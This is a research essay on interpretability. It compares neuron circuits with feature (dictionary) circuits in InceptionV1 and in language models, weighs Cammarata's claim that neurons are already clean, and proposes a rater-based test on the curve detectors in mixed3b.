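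In a typical circuit of heads and MLPs, 78% to 89% of the components appeared in at least half of the circuits for the same task, depending on the attribution method. In neuron circuits, about 4% did. Removing the neurons that did recur hurt their task far more than removing another task's neurons did, whereas removing the shared heads and MLPs hurt unrelated tasks almost as much as their own. So neither kind of circuit was both stable within a task and specific to it. Li and Subramani report preliminary evidence that feature circuits don't achieve both either.

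The two attribution methods also disagreed. Their neuron circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.16, meaning that 16% of the neurons in at least one circuit were in both. At that level of overlap, two circuits of 100 neurons each would share about 28. Fixed weights avoid some of this instability because they are the same for every image, but any method that uses activity to decide which weights to show could bring it back.

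Some groups of neurons do recur across texts. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, used ten million texts to search Llama 3.1 8B for neurons that are repeatedly important to the same predictions. One group of six neurons, in six layers, makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. When the researchers kept only these six, plus four neurons that rank among the most important for more than 20% of texts, and removed the other 86,006 in those layers, most such predictions were almost unchanged.

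Removing any one of the six neurons also had almost no effect, because the others compensated. Someone could read one of these neurons' weights correctly and still wrongly predict that removing it would matter. Tests of individual edges therefore need to remove groups of nodes as well.

Groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new texts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Shilov and colleagues note that their search could have missed many groups, so the true share could be higher. Still, this result is far from a general description of the model in terms of a few neurons at a time. Small circuits for selected tasks can give too favourable an impression.

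### Cammarata's reinterpretation of InceptionV1

The strongest challenge to feature circuits in vision comes from Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay published in October 2026. He argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* and led *Curve Circuits*, and he was one of the people who first described the problem that feature circuits are meant to solve.

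His main alternative is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns during training to detect new things that each resemble something it already detects. One language model neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic. His other candidate explanations, quoted by thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, include poor tools for looking at neurons, poor descriptions of them, and networks that learned badly because of their architecture or data.

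Cammarata now describes 4e:55, the neuron for cat faces and car fronts, as a detector of V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that pool tables activate it but a dobermann's face doesn't. Cammarata says InceptionV1 has more than a hundred similar neurons, each for a pose or outline that different objects share.

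If he is right, the usual argument about this neuron's weights no longer works. A positive weight from 4e:55 to a truck neuron would already have one meaning, that a V-shaped outline is evidence for a truck. Other inputs, such as fur, would count against a truck. A dictionary that replaced the neuron with a cat-face feature and a car-front feature would give each node a familiar name but hide that the network treats the two alike.

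However, it is easy to find a shared property after seeing the examples. Olah and colleagues also reported that this neuron responds to cat legs, which fit the new description less obviously. A better test would be to use the circuits group's method for curve detectors and draw plain V shapes at various angles and widths on blank backgrounds. If the new description is right, these shapes should activate the neuron about as strongly as cats and cars do, and rounded drawings of cats and cars should activate it much less.

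Cammarata also disputes the example that introduced superposition, in which mixed4d spreads a car signal over its dog neurons. He says that no later neuron reads the combination and that he has never seen another published circuit of this kind.

Feature-to-feature weights could help settle this. Suppose a dictionary for mixed4d contains a car feature spread over those dog neurons. The feature might be there only because it helps to reconstruct the activation vectors, which wouldn't show that the network uses it. If superposition is the right explanation, the car feature should also have strong, sensibly arranged weights to car or truck features in mixed4e, and removing it should weaken those features. If Cammarata is right, its weights should look no different from those of a random direction that overlaps equally with the dog neurons. Bozoukov's dictionaries cover both layers, so this test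 would take little new training.

The essay's most striking result comes from a retrained InceptionV1. The original has almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata kept the size and training data the same but made the kind of architectural changes that help deep networks learn, and he reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are then easy to interpret. He also trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, while the larger ones had separate neurons for many kinds of car. Under superposition, the smaller networks should instead have had more neurons that mix unrelated features.

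This is important evidence if others confirm it, but it concerns a different network. Cammarata agrees that the original architecture still produces messy late layers when he retrains it, though he attributes this to neurons growing into neighbouring territory. A dictionary might still be the best tool for the original mixed5b. The percentage also depends on what counts as easy to interpret, since a label such as "V shapes" or "animals facing left" can cover very different photographs.

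That question has dominated the response to his claims about language models. Each neuron has a positive and a negative "pole", and he estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function and another 7% or so have two related functions. He calls the audit preliminary and says that the numbers depend on how much weak activity one counts. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda thinks that the definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also worries that knowing part of what a neuron does won't guarantee a complete picture.

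### What newer measurements of neurons add

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), a technical companion to the essay, concludes that neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. One test keeps the most active neurons for each token and sets the others to zero. The model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, contains many small MLPs, called experts, and selects a few for each token. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts raised the loss by only 2.9%.

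inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post by a pseudonymous writer, repeated this on 23 models and asked how many neurons each needs to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has many more neurons, and it needed about twenty times as many of them per token. For someone trying to read a circuit, the number of nodes matters more than the share, so larger models could have cleaner neurons and still be harder to understand.

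*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and promotes the name John in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

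This suggests labelling nodes by their outgoing weights as well as by the images that activate them. For 4e:55, we would check whether the later neurons it excites also relate to V shapes. But the 1% figure concerns two concepts on the same input, so a neuron could contribute cats on some images and cars on others and still pass this test every time. The weight is the same for every image, so someone reading it has to allow for both concepts.

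### Training a network to have few weights

A third option is to change the network so that its own neurons and weights are easy to read. *Visualizing Weights* suggested networks with few nonzero weights in 2021, and Arora and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gao and others that trains language models directly to have sparse circuits. If training holds most weights at zero, each neuron has few enough connections for a person to look at all of them.

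Limiting the connections between neurons is appealing for circuits read from weights. Without a dictionary, there is no reconstruction error, and the circuit doesn't depend on how a dictionary was trained. The edges are the weights that the network uses. The limit also leaves each neuron less room to collect unrelated inputs, and a useless weight takes up a place that a useful one could have.

In a convolutional network, one could limit the number of whole kernels or of individual entries. A neuron in mixed3b's 5x5 branch has 6,400 expanded weights from mixed3a. Keeping 20 whole kernels would leave 500 weights and preserve the shape in each kernel. If the 500 weights were instead scattered over all 256 kernels, most kernels would have only two entries, too few to show an arc. Bottlenecks would also need care, since multiplying two sparse sets of weights can give a dense one. For example,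 if each of the 32 bottleneck channels has weights from eight different neurons, the channels together cover all 256.

Training with sparse weights produces a different network, which is a drawback. A sparse image classifier might detect curves more simply than InceptionV1 does, and learning how it works wouldn't tell us how InceptionV1 works. Limiting the weights could also reduce accuracy, because a neuron that would benefit from a hundred weak inputs can't have them. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 applies the same general strategy to a convolutional network, but he changed the architecture instead of restricting the weights. Comparing the two approaches at equal accuracy would show whether sparse weights add anything when the neurons are already readable.

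### A test on the curve detectors

All the numerical comparisons above come from language models. Bozoukov presents a circuit in InceptionV1 without a neuron circuit to compare it with. The curve detectors in mixed3b would be a good place for a direct comparison because *Curve Circuits* explained their neuron circuit well enough to rewrite it by hand.

The test needs new dictionaries for the whole of conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b, since those for single branches leave out most of the connections. I would train at least five per layer from different random starting points. The neuron circuit and the feature circuits then have to explain the same targets. I suggest three:

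- the activity of the ten known curve neurons, which favours neurons;
- the activity of the extra curve features that Gorton found in the gaps between them, which favours features;
- the activity of mixed3b 359, the neuron that responds to two different curves.

For the second target, the neuron circuit would end in the feature's encoder vector, which the 2020 definition of a circuit allows. To make this target depend less on any one dictionary, we should include only curve features that appear in most of the five dictionaries.

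To measure size and coverage, we would rank the earlier nodes by the standard deviation of their contribution to the target. We would keep the top $n$ and set the rest to their average value at each position. If $t$ is the target's activity in the full network and $\hat t$ its activity with only the circuit running, the share of its variance that the circuit recovers is

$$1-\frac{\mathbb E\big[(t-\hat t)^2\big]}{\mathrm{var}(t)}.$$

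Plotting this against $n$ shows how many nodes each kind of circuit needs to reach a given level, such as 80%. The feature circuits should be tested both with and without error nodes. It would also help to count the kernels a reader starts from. The ten curve neurons have 2,560 kernels from mixed3a neurons, or 20,480 from the features of an eightfold dictionary. At ten seconds per kernel, reading them all would take about 7 hours for the neurons and 57 hours for the features.

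To measure clarity, raters would see photographs from the whole range of a node's activity and write a label for it, without knowing whether it is a feature or a neuron. Other raters would use the label to predict how active the node is on new photographs.

We should test the edges in a separate experiment. Raters would see the labels of two nodes and the grid of weights between them, and predict what happens to the later node when we remove the earlier one at a particular position. Many people could guess from the labels alone that a short curve excites a longer one, so one control group should see only the labels. Another should see the labels and the grid rotated by a random angle. The main group's gain in accuracy over these controls would measure what the weights contribute. We should also remove groups of similar nodes together, in case neighbouring curve detectors compensate for one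 another as the six "an" neurons do.

The two sides would predict different results:

| Measurement | If features are easier to understand | If neurons are good enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nodes needed for the ten curve neurons | Fewer features than neurons | About the same |
| Decoder vectors of the main curve features | Spread over several neurons | Close to single neurons |
| Kernels into the extra curve features | Clean arcs only when drawn from features | Clean arcs from neurons too |
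| Positive weights into the two halves of neuron 359 | One arc for each half | Both arcs in each half, or arcs that change between dictionaries |
| Gain from seeing the weights | Larger for features | Equal, or larger for neurons |
| Circuits from different dictionaries | Mostly the same nodes and edges | Agreement only where features match neurons |

I suspect feature circuits and neuron circuits would be about equally easy to understand for the ten known neurons. *Curve Detectors* argues that these neurons have no meaningful second function, so a dictionary would have little to separate, and it would add reconstruction error and extra ReLU-dependent edges. I expect feature circuits to be easier to understand than neuron circuits for the gaps in the family and for neuron 359.

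Because these neurons are unusually clean, a tie or a loss for features there would be weak evidence about the later blocks, whereas a clear win would be hard to dismiss. The same measurements on 4e:55 would test the disputed case, but they would be harder to interpret because it has no agreed neuron circuit. Raters could label the neuron and the features that a dictionary splits it into. We could then compare how well the neuron's label ("V shapes") and the features' labels ("cat faces" and "car fronts") predict the neuron's effect on the next layer for photographs that the raters haven't seen.
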